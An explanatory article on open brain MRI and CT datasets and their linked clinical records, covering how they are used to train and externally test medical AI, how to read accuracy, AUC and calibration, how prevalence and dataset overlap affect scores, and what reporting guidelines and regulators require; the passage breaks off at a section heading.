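# Open brain-imaging datasets for testing medical AI: benefits, risks and the role of linked clinical data

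## What is an open brain-imaging dataset, and how is it used to test AI?

An open brain-imaging dataset is a collection of brain scans that outside researchers can download freely or obtain by signing a data use agreement, a contract that limits what they may do with the files. Most of these datasets include some linked clinical metadata, such as the patient's age and diagnosis, and sometimes test scores, treatment or what happened to the patient years later. Many also include acquisition metadata, which describe the scanner and its settings. Developers of medical AI use these datasets to train models and to test whether a finished model works on patients whose scans were not used to build it. Testing is the more demanding use because it requires a trustworthy reference answer for every patient, which the scan alone does not supply.

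### CT, MRI and the shape of a scan

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the head from many angles and reconstructs a map of how strongly each point absorbs them. It is fast, shows fresh bleeding and broken bone well, and measures density on a fixed scale where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio pulses. The pulses disturb hydrogen nuclei, mostly in the body's water and fat, and the scanner records the signal the nuclei emit as they settle back. MRI shows soft tissue in much finer detail than CT, but its brightness values have no fixed unit, so the same healthy tissue can measure 300 on one scanner and 900 on another.

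An MRI examination usually consists of several sequences, each using different pulses and timings to make particular tissues stand out. T1-weighted scans show the anatomy clearly, with fluid dark, so they are usually used to measure brain shrinkage. A contrast-enhanced T1 scan follows an injection of a gadolinium compound, which leaks into tissue where the blood-brain barrier has broken down and makes many tumours appear bright. T2-weighted scans make fluid bright, including the swelling around a lesion. FLAIR is similar to T2 but suppresses the signal from the ordinary fluid in and around the brain, so damage next to the fluid-filled ventricles is easier to see. Stroke datasets often add diffusion-weighted imaging, which tracks the movement of water molecules.

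Field strength, the strength of the scanner's magnet, is measured in tesla (T). Hospitals mostly use 1.5 T and 3 T scanners, and some research centres have 7 T ones. A stronger field gives more signal, which the operator can use to get finer detail or a shorter scan.

A brain scan produces a 3D volume, a grid of small boxes called voxels. Software can also cut the volume into 2D slices and treat each as a separate picture. A research scan with voxels of about 1 mm may yield 170 slices from one head, so a dataset advertised as 20,000 slice images could come from fewer than 120 people. Routine hospital scans often have much thicker slices. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues, 2025) measured voxel spacing in 14 public collections. Several research sets had spacing of about 1 mm in every direction, while the stroke set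 ISLES22 and the epilepsy surgery set EPISURG included slices more than 4 mm thick. At that thickness, a small lesion may appear on only one slice or on none.

### One scan's route from the hospital to a test

Suppose a 68-year-old man comes to Massachusetts General Hospital after a first seizure and has an MRI scan and an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Having both would qualify him for the Brain Imaging and Neurophysiology Database (BIND). *The Brain Imaging and Neurophysiology Database* (Maschke, Hadar and colleagues, 2025) describes the route his scan would take.

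The scanner writes DICOM files, the standard format for hospital imaging. Each file contains image data and a header of labelled fields, including the patient's name, the date, the scanner model and settings such as echo time. To de-identify the data, the hospital's own service then removes identifying fields and shifts the dates, other software removes names from the written reports, and a text-recognition program looks for writing in the images. Many research archives also delete or blur the face, which is recognisable in a 3D head scan.

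A program called dcm2niix then converts the DICOM files to NIfTI, a simpler research format consisting of an array of numbers and a short header that maps each voxel to a position in space. The conversion drops most of the DICOM header, so acquisition metadata have to be stored in a separate file. Because hospitals name their sequences inconsistently, the BIND team identified T1, T2 and FLAIR scans mainly from the recorded settings.

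The files go into folders that follow the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a convention for file names and folder layout. The man's T1 scan might end up as `sub-0412/ses-01/anat/sub-0412_ses-01_T1w.nii.gz`, meaning subject 412, first session, anatomical scan. This naming lets a program find every T1 scan among thousands of folders. The clinical data are in a table, in BIDS usually `participants.tsv`, with one row per person, such as "0412, 68, male, epilepsy". BIND has its own clinical tables, which include findings that a language model extracted from the radiology reports.

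BIDS specifies where information goes in a dataset but can't ensure that researchers supply it. *An OpenMind for 3D medical vision self-supervised learning* (Wald, Ulrich and colleagues, 2024) pooled 800 studies from OpenNeuro, a public repository that requires BIDS, but found that the studies reported age, sex, health status and scanner details inconsistently.

Before a model sees the scan, somebody has to preprocess it. Typical steps are:

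- turning every volume to the same orientation, because a program that ignores the header can otherwise mistake left for right;
- correcting gradual brightness changes caused by an uneven magnetic field;
- registration, which aligns the brain to a standard template or to the patient's other scans;
- skull-stripping, which removes everything but the brain;
- intensity scaling, often by subtracting the scan's mean brightness and dividing by its standard deviation.

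*BrainScape* (Yasinzai, Mito and Pedersen, 2025) cites an estimate that two or three researchers need six to nine months to download and process raw data from thousands of participants. This helps explain why developers like preprocessed collections.

In the test, the model takes the processed volume as input and returns, for example, a probability of 0.83 that the patient has epilepsy. The tester compares this with the reference standard, the source of the answer that counts as correct. Here that would be the diagnosis in the man's row of the table.

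### The main kinds of dataset

Research cohorts recruit participants and scan them according to a plan. ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, has followed more than 2,500 people in the United States and Canada, and its linked data include blood and spinal fluid markers, genetics and post-mortem findings. According to a notice on its website, the repository is under review and may be modified to comply with US administration directives. The largest collection from OASIS Brains, OASIS-3, draws on 30 years of studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease at Washington University in St. Louis. The smaller OASIS-4 covers 663 people whom doctors assessed for memory disorders, a group closer to the patients a diagnostic model would be used on in practice. UK Biobank scanned its 100,000th volunteer in July 2025 and is now scanning 60,000 of them a second time. Research teams anywhere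 can apply to use the data at low cost, according to the BBC's *Biggest human imaging study scans 100,000th person*.

Challenge sets are made for competitions such as BraTS (brain tumours) and ISLES (stroke). They contain scans on which experts have outlined the lesion, and entrants build models that draw the outline automatically. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outlined region and the experts', divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). These sets show in detail where the lesion lies but usually include much less information about the patient.

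Pooled archives gather scans that other people collected. OpenNeuro hosts whole studies as separate datasets. OpenMind combines the structural and diffusion scans from 800 of those studies into one download, and FOMO300K also includes scans from sources outside OpenNeuro.

Hospital archives, such as BIND and the *MR-RATE Dataset*, contain scans from ordinary care. MR-RATE pairs brain and spine MRI with the radiologists' reports. Scotland has a single image archive for a health system serving more than five million people, and *Platform enabling population-level imaging and data linkage in Scotland* describes tools that de-identify its images on request. According to the Health Research Authority's *Brain Health Data Pilot* summary, Scotland's Brain Health Data links brain scans to records of hospital admissions and medicine use inside a restricted computer network. Researchers must bring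 their models to the data, so it is open only in a loose sense.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Access | Linked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | Over 2,500 participants | Research sites, US and Canada | Application through its online archive | Clinical assessments, PET, fluid markers, genetics, neuropathology |
| OASIS-3 | 1,379 people, 2,842 MRI sessions | Washington University studies | Data use agreement | Clinical and cognitive data, PET |
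| UK Biobank | 100,000 people scanned | UK volunteers | Approved proposal and fee | Genetics, activity monitoring, health data |
| BraTS 2025 | 4,432 patients in four sets, by Luu and colleagues' count | Many hospitals | Download | Tumour outlines |
| ISLES 2022 | 400 patients, same count | Stroke centres | Download of the public part | Stroke outlines |
| OpenNeuro | Over 1,200 studies, 51,300 people (2025) | Research groups worldwide | Free download | Varies by study |
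| OpenMind | 113,921 volumes, about 34,000 people | 800 OpenNeuro studies | Free download | Age, sex, health status where known |
| FOMO300K | 306,207 scans | Public datasets, including OpenNeuro | Online request, automatic approval | Age, sex, diagnostic group where known |
| BIND | 1.79 million scans, about 38,900 patients | Two US hospital systems | Data use agreement, proof of ethics training | Reports, EEG or sleep recordings |
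| MR-RATE | 705,254 volumes, 84,137 patients | Clinical examinations | Acceptance of terms, non-commercial | Radiology reports |
| Brain Health Data | About 417,000 MRI and 846,000 CT head studies | NHS Scotland | Panel approval, secure network | Admissions, medicines, reports |

The datasets' sizes are not strictly comparable, because a "scan" can be a whole examination, one sequence or an image that software derived from another. About 43,000 of OpenMind's 114,000 volumes are maps or images that Wald and colleagues computed from 15,000 diffusion scans. Counts of people also vary with the release and the counting rule. For ADNI, the dataset's own figure is "over 2,500", while Wald and colleagues list 1,563 patients and Luu and colleagues list 4,068 subjects.

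### What pooling adds, and what it leaves out

Luu and colleagues searched for public MRI datasets of the adult brain in mid-2025 and profiled 54, with a stated total of 538,031 subjects. The true figure is nearer 138,000, because the stated total counts all 500,000 members of UK Biobank, of whom only 100,000 have been scanned. The other 53 datasets contribute about 38,000 people. The survey found that the largest datasets consist mostly of healthy or ageing volunteers, while those covering patients with specific diseases are small. Brain tumours are comparatively well represented, with about 8,400 subjects, but there are only 319 subjects with multiple sclerosis, across four datasets.

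Pooling datasets adds variety. *A large-scale heterogeneous 3D magnetic resonance brain imaging dataset for self-supervised learning* (Cerri, Munk and colleagues, 2025) describes FOMO260K, the part of FOMO300K that anyone can download without a request. It combines scans of 55,378 people from 910 sources. A fifth of the scans have slices thicker than 3 mm, compared with 7% in OpenMind. The team uses this thickness as a rough sign of clinical rather than research imaging. FOMO260K also includes several sequence types, scans from low-field and very high-field magnets, and brains with large abnormalities.

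The 910 sources cover scanners and scan types unevenly. Where the source recorded the details, 80% of the scans came from Siemens machines and 81% from 3 T magnets. Nearly every source has T1 scans, but only about 32 (3.5%) have FLAIR.

Disease information is even more limited. Cerri and colleagues had a diagnostic group for about 64,000 of FOMO260K's 78,000 imaging sessions. Of those, 64% belonged to controls, 24% to people with brain tumours, 4% to people with stroke and 3% to people with mental disorders. Dementia accounted for about 300 sessions. The same comparison found 85% controls and no dementia in OpenMind. Much of the increase in tumour sessions, from about 200 in OpenMind to 16,000 in FOMO260K, also comes from a single hospital collection at Yale, which contributes 11,877 sessions from 1,430 people with brain metastases. The labels are also coarse. When a source had no diagnosis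 file, the team took the diagnosis from the publication or the dataset's general description, which may describe the group better than the individual.

BrainScape, a set of 160 public datasets with software that downloads and prepares them, has similar gaps. It covers 27,227 people, and Yasinzai and colleagues report a brain disorder for 4,668 of them. Scanner information is missing for 47% of the scans. The 1,470 tumour patients appear to come from one dataset, BraTS, which is also the only one of the 160 with contrast-enhanced scans. A model could identify the tumour patients by recognising BraTS images, without learning anything about tumours.

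The datasets that are easiest to obtain often have the fewest known answers to check a model against. This is partly because many studies on OpenNeuro are psychology experiments on healthy volunteers. Yasinzai and colleagues also point out that small open datasets typically leave out sensitive demographic and genetic details, which keeps the privacy risk low and the data free to download. Datasets with rich clinical records tend to require an application for access.

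Pooled archives are better suited to pretraining, in which a model learns general features from unlabelled scans, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Developers then adapt the resulting foundation model to particular tasks using a small number of labelled cases. Cerri and colleagues pretrained a model on FOMO260K, adapted it with 20 labelled examples per task and compared it with a model that had not been pretrained. The pretrained model produced better outlines on all five test datasets, but the gains were modest, at 0.3 to 1.5 points on a 100-point Dice scale. The two models also used different training recipes, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement.

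Nearly every OpenMind scan is also in FOMO260K. FOMO-MRI warns users in the dataset card for *FOMO45K*, a smaller preprocessed release, not to combine the FOMO collections because they share scans. A developer who pretrains a model on one of these archives and tests it on another is therefore likely to test it on some of the same people.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal weights, and the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, such as when to stop training. The test set should stay untouched until those choices are final, because each choice based on a result fits the model a little more closely to the data that produced it. The split must be patient-level, with all of one person's scans in the same set. In the Yale collection, which averages more than 20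 scans per patient, a random split by scan would put almost every patient's scans in more than one set.

A test is internal if the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a source that wasn't used to build it. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the validation set. Wood, Guilhem and colleagues did both kinds of test with a model that detects abnormalities on brain MRI. They trained and internally tested it on 81,936 examinations from two UK National Health Service hospitals, dating from 2008 to 2019, then tested it on 1,369 examinations that four other hospitals collected between 2022 and 2024.

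Some benchmarks fall between the two. Wald and colleagues tuned pretraining methods on four datasets and held back eleven others until the tuning was finished, which guards well against choosing methods because they happen to score well on the test data. For each of the eleven, however, they adapted the model on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. Their scores therefore measure how well a pretrained model adapts to a new dataset when given labelled examples from it, not how well a finished product would work at a hospital that supplies none.

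Entrants in the FOMO25 challenge of 2025 pretrained models on about 60,000 public scans, then adapted them using only 21 clinical cases for detecting infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked vessel) and 25 for meningiomas (a type of tumour). The organisers scored the models on 400 and 132 clinical cases respectively, all from outside the training sources. Before the deadline, they used a fifth of the evaluation data for a leaderboard, so that fifth served as a validation set for any team that adjusted its model after looking at the leaderboard.

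### Reading the scores

In an invented example, a model for detecting dementia is tested on 200 people from an outside hospital, 40 of whom have dementia according to the reference standard. A confusion matrix sorts the results.

| | Dementia | No dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags dementia | 32 | 24 |
| Model does not flag | 8 | 136 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model correctly identifies, 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly identifies, 136 of 160, or 85%. Plain accuracy is 168 of 200, or 84%, but a model that labels everyone healthy would reach 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (0.80 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.825. The model that labels everyone healthy would get 0.5, which is chance.

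With only forty patients, the 95% confidence interval around that sensitivity runs from roughly 65% to 90%, and adding a thousand healthy volunteers would not narrow it. For estimating sensitivity, the number of patients with the disease therefore matters more than the total size of the dataset.

The proportion of flagged people who have dementia also depends on how common dementia is in the group tested. In this test, 32 of the 56 people flagged have dementia, or 57%. If the model were used with the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 5% have dementia, only about 22% of those flagged would have it. Recruiters or challenge organisers often choose the share of patients in an open dataset, so a general practice could learn very little from the 57% figure.

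All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as positive. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. The example has 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs, so with no ties, an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranks 5,760 of them correctly. Random scoring would again give 0.5 on average.

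A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Among people to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient whose real risk is 60% might then be given a risk of 30%. A model trained on a dataset in which half the people had the disease will often overstate the risk in a clinic where one in twenty has it. A tester can detect this only with scans from people who resemble the clinic's patients and a reliable diagnosis for each of them.

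## What does testing on another source's scans show, and what does it leave unproved?

The patients in an internal test met the same entry rules as the training patients, were scanned on the same machines and were diagnosed by the same clinicians. An internal test therefore can't show whether the model works only under those conditions.

Most Alzheimer's models are trained on ADNI, whose sites scan volunteers under tightly controlled protocols. According to *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans*, scans from memory clinics vary in quality, and many clinic patients have a cause of dementia other than Alzheimer's or several causes at once. An ADNI-trained model also learns how ADNI's clinicians distinguish dementia from mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that falls short of dementia, and another clinic may distinguish them differently.

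Tumour models have the same problem. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested its tumour classifier on images from one public collection and acknowledges that the results apply only to data of that kind. The collection didn't include ages, sexes or hospital names, so the study couldn't check whether the classifier works equally well for different groups of patients.

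Scans from a different scanner can still come from the same source. Turrisi, Verri and Barla (2024), in *Deep learning-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a network on 1.5 T scans from ADNI's first phase and used 80 3 T scans from the same phase as their "external" test set. An earlier version of the study, *The effect of data augmentation and 3D-CNN depth on Alzheimer's Disease detection* (2023), reports an accuracy of about 82% on the internal test and 71% on the 3 T scans. The drop shows that the network was somewhat sensitive to how the scans were made. Because both test sets came from ADNI, the result doesn't show how well the network would work with patients from elsewhere or other doctors' diagnoses. Even so, the study tested its model more widely than most of the 11 earlier Alzheimer's papers that Turrisi and colleagues examined, only two of which tested a model on a second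 dataset.

### The case for open test data

The simplest argument for open data is that it lets other people check results. One Alzheimer's network had a published accuracy of 99%. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) report in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* that two other groups ran its public code for comparison and both got 82%. Outsiders can't run such a check if a model's developer keeps both the code and the patient data private.

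Open data can also make it possible to compare models fairly, but only if researchers use the same patients from it. The 11 papers in Turrisi and colleagues' review all used ADNI, but their samples ranged from 170 to 1,662, and eight didn't state which phase of ADNI the scans came from. Their accuracies are therefore not comparable. Wen and colleagues addressed this problem by releasing software that converts ADNI, OASIS and the Australian study AIBL to a common format and evaluates every model in the same way.

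Public scans also help people who can't easily obtain clinical ones, such as developers without a hospital partner and outsiders who want to audit someone else's model. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026), working at a university in Ghana without a grant, compared six tumour classifiers using public images and one rented processor. The study found a serious fault, discussed below, in one of the six.

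A hospital that sees ten patients a year with a rare disease needs five years to collect 50 cases, which is still a small test set. Pooling cases from many hospitals is the only quick way to get more. Open collections have so far done little pooling outside brain tumours. Even multiple sclerosis, which is not especially rare, has little coverage.

### Alzheimer's models outside ADNI

Later work usually starts from a comparison by Wen and colleagues. They trained several kinds of model on ADNI to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, and didn't use the test sets until peer review was over. They then tested the models on held-out ADNI participants, on AIBL, which has similar entry criteria and scanning methods, and on an early OASIS collection, which differs in both. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five trained copies of each model.

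| Model | ADNI validation | ADNI test | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D network, whole brain | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 3D network, hippocampus region only | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Linear classifier on grey-matter maps | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2D network, one person's slices on both sides of the split | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The first three models' scores held up well on the Australian data but fell by 0.17 to 0.20 on OASIS. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the drop. The OASIS collection they used counts anyone with a Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) above 0 as having Alzheimer's disease. The CDR is a clinician's score in which 0 means no dementia, 0.5 very mild or questionable dementia and 1 mild dementia, so the Alzheimer's group in OASIS includes people whom ADNI might well have classified as having MCI. The participants' ages and the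 scanning protocols also differed, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes. But every model, including the plain linear one, scored between 0.61 and 0.73 on OASIS, which suggests that the mismatch between the datasets mattered more than the design of any particular model.

For the fourth row, the team deliberately made the mistake of letting slices from the same person into both training and validation, to see how much this inflated the score. The model looked perfect in validation but did worse on proper test sets.

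Success on AIBL also didn't carry over to a harder task. In predicting which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's disease, the whole-brain network scored 0.73 on ADNI but 0.50 on AIBL, which is chance. Only 33 AIBL participants qualified for that test, and they were older than ADNI's, so the AIBL figure is rough. Still, a model can clearly be validated on AIBL for one question but not for another.

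More recent results are just as mixed. *LoV3D* (2026) presents a model that reasons from regional brain volumes and tests it, without retraining, on two outside datasets. On MIRIAD, a London dataset of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls, the model classified 95.4% of scans correctly. On AIBL, where it had to separate normal, MCI and dementia, accuracy was 82.9% and balanced accuracy 74.2%. The accuracy of the model in *ConvNeXt–KAN* fell from 94.5% on held-out OASIS images to 61.6% on 292 images from another public collection with the same four stage names.

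### When the ranking holds and the probabilities don't

*AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a model that ranks people well but is poorly calibrated. The model classifies people as normal or as having MCI or Alzheimer's disease from one T1 scan. The researchers developed it on 597 ADNI participants, registered the analysis plan in advance, locked the model files with cryptographic hashes and ran a single test on OASIS-3.

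The AUC of Lepcha and colleagues' model, averaged over the three groups, rose from 0.745 on ADNI to 0.780 on OASIS-3. All nine of the alternatives they tested also scored higher on OASIS-3, including a weak 3D network that rose from 0.616 to 0.753, so the increase doesn't show that their model generalises unusually well. They conclude that OASIS-3 was an easier test of ranking, partly because it includes so many clearly normal people.

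Calibration, however, worsened, with the expected calibration error rising from 0.045 to 0.167. This measure groups predictions into ten bins by the model's confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, with larger bins counting for more. The model overestimated the risk of impairment across the whole range.

Most of this follows from the difference in patient mix. In ADNI, 48% of participants were impaired, compared with 26% in OASIS-3. If nothing else differed, Bayes' rule would correct the predictions by multiplying the odds of impairment by (0.26/0.74) / (0.48/0.52), or about 0.38. A predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) would then become about 28% (odds of 0.38).

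However, the people with Alzheimer's disease in OASIS-3 were at an earlier stage, and two thirds had a CDR of only 0.5. The model correctly classified 42% of them and labelled another 38% as MCI. Adjusting for prevalence alone cannot fix this, because patients with the same label no longer have the same kind of scan.

The error can also go the other way. *Artificial Intelligence for Dementia Research Methods Optimization* (2023) describes how patients can be underrepresented among research volunteers. A model that is well calibrated on such volunteers will underestimate the probability of disease in a clinic. In either case, a developer who wants to use the probabilities has to recalibrate them on people like those the model will serve, then check the result on other people from the same place.

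OASIS-3 also shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the reference standard. Lepcha and colleagues' model led its nine alternatives when scored against clinicians' diagnoses, but the lead was never statistically significant. When the same models were scored against groups based on the CDR score, using almost all the same scans, it significantly beat seven of the nine.

### Six tumour models that looked the same

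Asare's study is the best recent argument for using external testing to choose between models. Asare trained six models on 4,523 images from a popular public collection to recognise glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. The models included ordinary image networks and two foundation models, one of them pretrained on medical images. On 1,600 test images from the same collection, their accuracies ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

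The external images came from BDNeuro-MRI, a dataset described as being from a hospital in Bangladesh. Asare removed the 72% that duplicated images in the training collection, leaving 1,675. Accuracy on these ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant.

| Model | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Internal calibration error | External calibration error |
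|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (general image model) | 95.3% | 95.0% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny (small convolutional network) | 95.0% | 93.1% | 0.035 | 0.047 |
| Swin-V2-S (general image model) | 94.5% | 86.0% | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| MedSigLIP-448 (medical foundation model) | 95.4% | 77.6% | 0.039 | 0.205 |

The medical foundation model had the best validation score of the six, so a developer who relied on that score would have picked the model that did worst on the other source's scans. It also made dangerous errors, labelling about 320 of the 1,453 tumour images as showing no tumour, and it was often confident when wrong. A weighted combination of all six models fell to 78.3% because the weights, set on the validation data, heavily favoured this model. A plain average of the six stayed at 95.0%.

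Its AUC, however, fell only from 0.985 to 0.981. The model still ranked the images of each class well above the others, but its scores had shifted, so picking the class with the highest score gave the wrong answer much more often. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden this failure. Because the ranking held up, the model might be repairable with some labelled local images, unlike a model that can't detect the tumours at all.

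The 95.0% also warrants some caution. Asare trained each model once, so chance in training could explain part of the spread in scores. The test counts single 2D images, and there is no way to tell how many patients they came from. Nobody can fully verify where BDNeuro-MRI originated. The study is good evidence that internal scores can't separate these models, but weaker evidence that ViT-L/16 would classify 95% of a hospital's patients correctly.

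### How many patients, and how common is the disease?

Suppose a model detects 90% of the patients with a disease in an external test. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of patients who have the disease. With 50 patients:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.083

With 500 patients it is 0.026. So the first test gives 90% plus or minus about 8 points, and the second 90% plus or minus less than 3. If a hospital wants to rule out a sensitivity below 85%, only the larger test will do. (With 50 patients the approximation is a bit crude. A better method gives a range of 79% to 96%.)

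Counting scans rather than patients can overstate the precision of a test. MIRIAD has 523 scans from 69 people, and LoV3D correctly classified all 346 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. If those scans came from 346 different patients, the true sensitivity would very likely be above 98%, but they came from only 46. Even if all 46 patients count as separate successes, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 92%. The model's only errors were on 24 of the 177 scans of healthy people, which it labelled as MCI. These are still false alarms, although the developers reasonably attribute them to forcing a three-way model into a two-way test.

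The shortage of patients is worse in subgroups. When Lepcha and colleagues split their OASIS-3 results by scanner, one scanner model had 100 participants, only four of whom had MCI. The AUC for that group was 0.688, with an interval from 0.559 to 0.811, which could reflect a real weakness or just chance.

How common the disease is also matters, as in the earlier dementia example. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be tested on 1,000 people.

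| | Half have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 450/500 = 90% | 45/140 = 32% |

Open test sets cover both ends of this range. Three quarters of Asare's internal test images show a tumour, because the collection's curator chose equal numbers of images for the four classes, three of which are tumours. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) used a version of OASIS-3 in which 5.0% of the scans come from people with Alzheimer's disease. A clinic can recalculate the table using its own prevalence.

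At low prevalence, the chance that a flagged person is ill depends mostly on specificity, and estimating specificity precisely requires testing many healthy people. If a test on only 50 healthy people gives a specificity of 90%, the true value might be anywhere from about 82% to 98%. At 5% prevalence, the chance that a flagged person is ill could then be anywhere from roughly 20% to 70%, which is too wide a range for planning a service.

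The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity at every prevalence, but both often change with prevalence. Where the disease is less common, it may also be at an earlier stage, as in OASIS-3, and so harder to detect. In that case, the 32% could be too high.

### When the outside dataset doesn't fit the model

Another difficulty in externally testing models that use clinical data is that the second dataset rarely has the same columns. OASIS-3 doesn't include several of the memory and thinking tests that ADNI uses, so *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* uses only the clinical inputs that both datasets have. In *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026), the internal test measured progression within three years, while the OASIS-3 test measured progression by the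 next recorded visit, whenever that was. The model also predicts nine other illnesses, but the researchers could test only eight because nobody in OASIS-3 with the relevant records had the ninth, a chronic lung disease.

These compromises are sensible, but they mean that the external score measures performance on a slightly different task from the internal one, so the gap between the two is hard to interpret.

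*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* describes a model trained on ADNI and tested on AIBL. AIBL lacked one of the PET scans and many of the cognitive scores that the model needed, so the researchers retrained parts of it on about half of AIBL and tested it on the other half. Like Wald and colleagues' benchmark, this tests how well a model adapts, so it isn't external validation.

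Diagnostic labels also have to be matched between datasets. *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) describes an AIBL panel that stages people using extensive testing, but it groups people in OASIS-3 by CDR: 0 for normal, 0.5 for MCI and 1 or more for Alzheimer's disease. Under that rule, the 126 people with a CDR of 0.5 in Lepcha and colleagues' Alzheimer's group would count as having MCI. The same person can therefore be labelled as having MCI in one OASIS-3 study and Alzheimer's disease in another.

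### Can open data replace a local test?

Testing on an open dataset doesn't show that a model will work at a particular hospital, mainly because the results apply only to the places that contributed scans. The hospital needs to know how the model will do on its own scanners and referrals, at the disease prevalence it sees. Open datasets also usually leave out scans that failed quality checks and patients who didn't fit the study, which are the cases most likely to cause problems in practice.

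ADNI-trained models have performed worse when researchers tested them in clinics. When Klöppel and colleagues tested a classifier in a memory clinic, its AUC for Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.96 to 0.76, according to *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans*. Their report, *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic*, covers 134 local cases. For 28 patients with MCI whose later course was known, the software predicted progression with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.80 on its training data and 0.81 for the clinicians. With only 28 patients, this doesn't prove the clinicians were better, but it gives no reason to think the software would have helped them. *Artificial Intelligence for Dementia Research Methods Optimization* cites another ADNI-trained network, which predicted brain shrinkage with a mean squared error of 0.31 on ADNI and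 0.41 on memory-clinic data.

Unlike a test on archived scans, a prospective test enrols patients as they arrive, and the researchers fix the model and the analysis before anyone knows the answers. The hospital can first run the model without showing doctors the output. Only a later stage, in which doctors see the output, can show whether they make better decisions and whether patients benefit. A model with 95% accuracy may not improve care if it flags only the tumours that every radiologist would have seen anyway.

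Claims of prospective testing also need checking. The review *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease* rightly argues that good results on public datasets are necessary but not sufficient and that models need prospective testing. But its examples all use existing research data, with models trained on one phase of ADNI and tested on another, or trained on ADNI and tested on AIBL.

Supporters of open data reply that local and prospective tests are slow and expensive, and that most models don't deserve them. The evidence here supports them. Without involving any patients, Asare found that a model missed more than a fifth of the tumour images. Wen and colleagues' slice model dropped from a perfect score to 0.75 when it was tested on people whose scans weren't in its training data. A hospital that had started with a prospective trial of either model would have spent months finding out the same thing.

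However, the best way to decide whether to reject a model is to compare it with similar models on the same scans. All of Wen and colleagues' models did badly on OASIS, probably in part because of its labels, so a strict cut-off there would have rejected sound models along with weak ones. A model that does badly where similar models do well, as the medical foundation model did on BDNeuro-MRI, has a problem of its own. A pass is weaker evidence than such a failure, but it justifies testing the model locally, ideally on enough patients to narrow the margins above to a range a clinician could act on.

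### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Three sets of guidelines address most of these issues. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, calls for researchers to describe the development and test data separately, identify differences between them in setting, entry criteria, predictors and outcome, and justify the sample size. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated the same year, covers how researchers divided the data, whether they kept patients or only images separate, and whether they tested on external data. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers of such studies judge how likely the results are to be biased and whether the patients resemble the ones they care about.

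The checklists improve what authors disclose, but a paper can follow every item and still describe a poor test. Regulators, however, can refuse a product. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. These call for test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data, with attention to any overlap in patients, sites or acquisition methods.

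The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk systems. It requires their test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical and functional setting in which the system will be used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start of these requirements.

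None of these documents rules out open data, but a developer who relies on a public collection has to show who the patients were and why they resemble the people the device is for. ADNI's records make this possible, at least for research volunteers, but a developer can't do this with a folder of tumour images that has no patient identifiers, ages or hospital names.

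## What do linked clinical records add, and how reliable are they?

A developer can use an unlabelled brain scan to check that a model runs and returns a plausible answer, but not to check whether the answer is right. Each type of linked clinical record allows a different test, but errors in the record also affect the model's score.

### What each record makes testable

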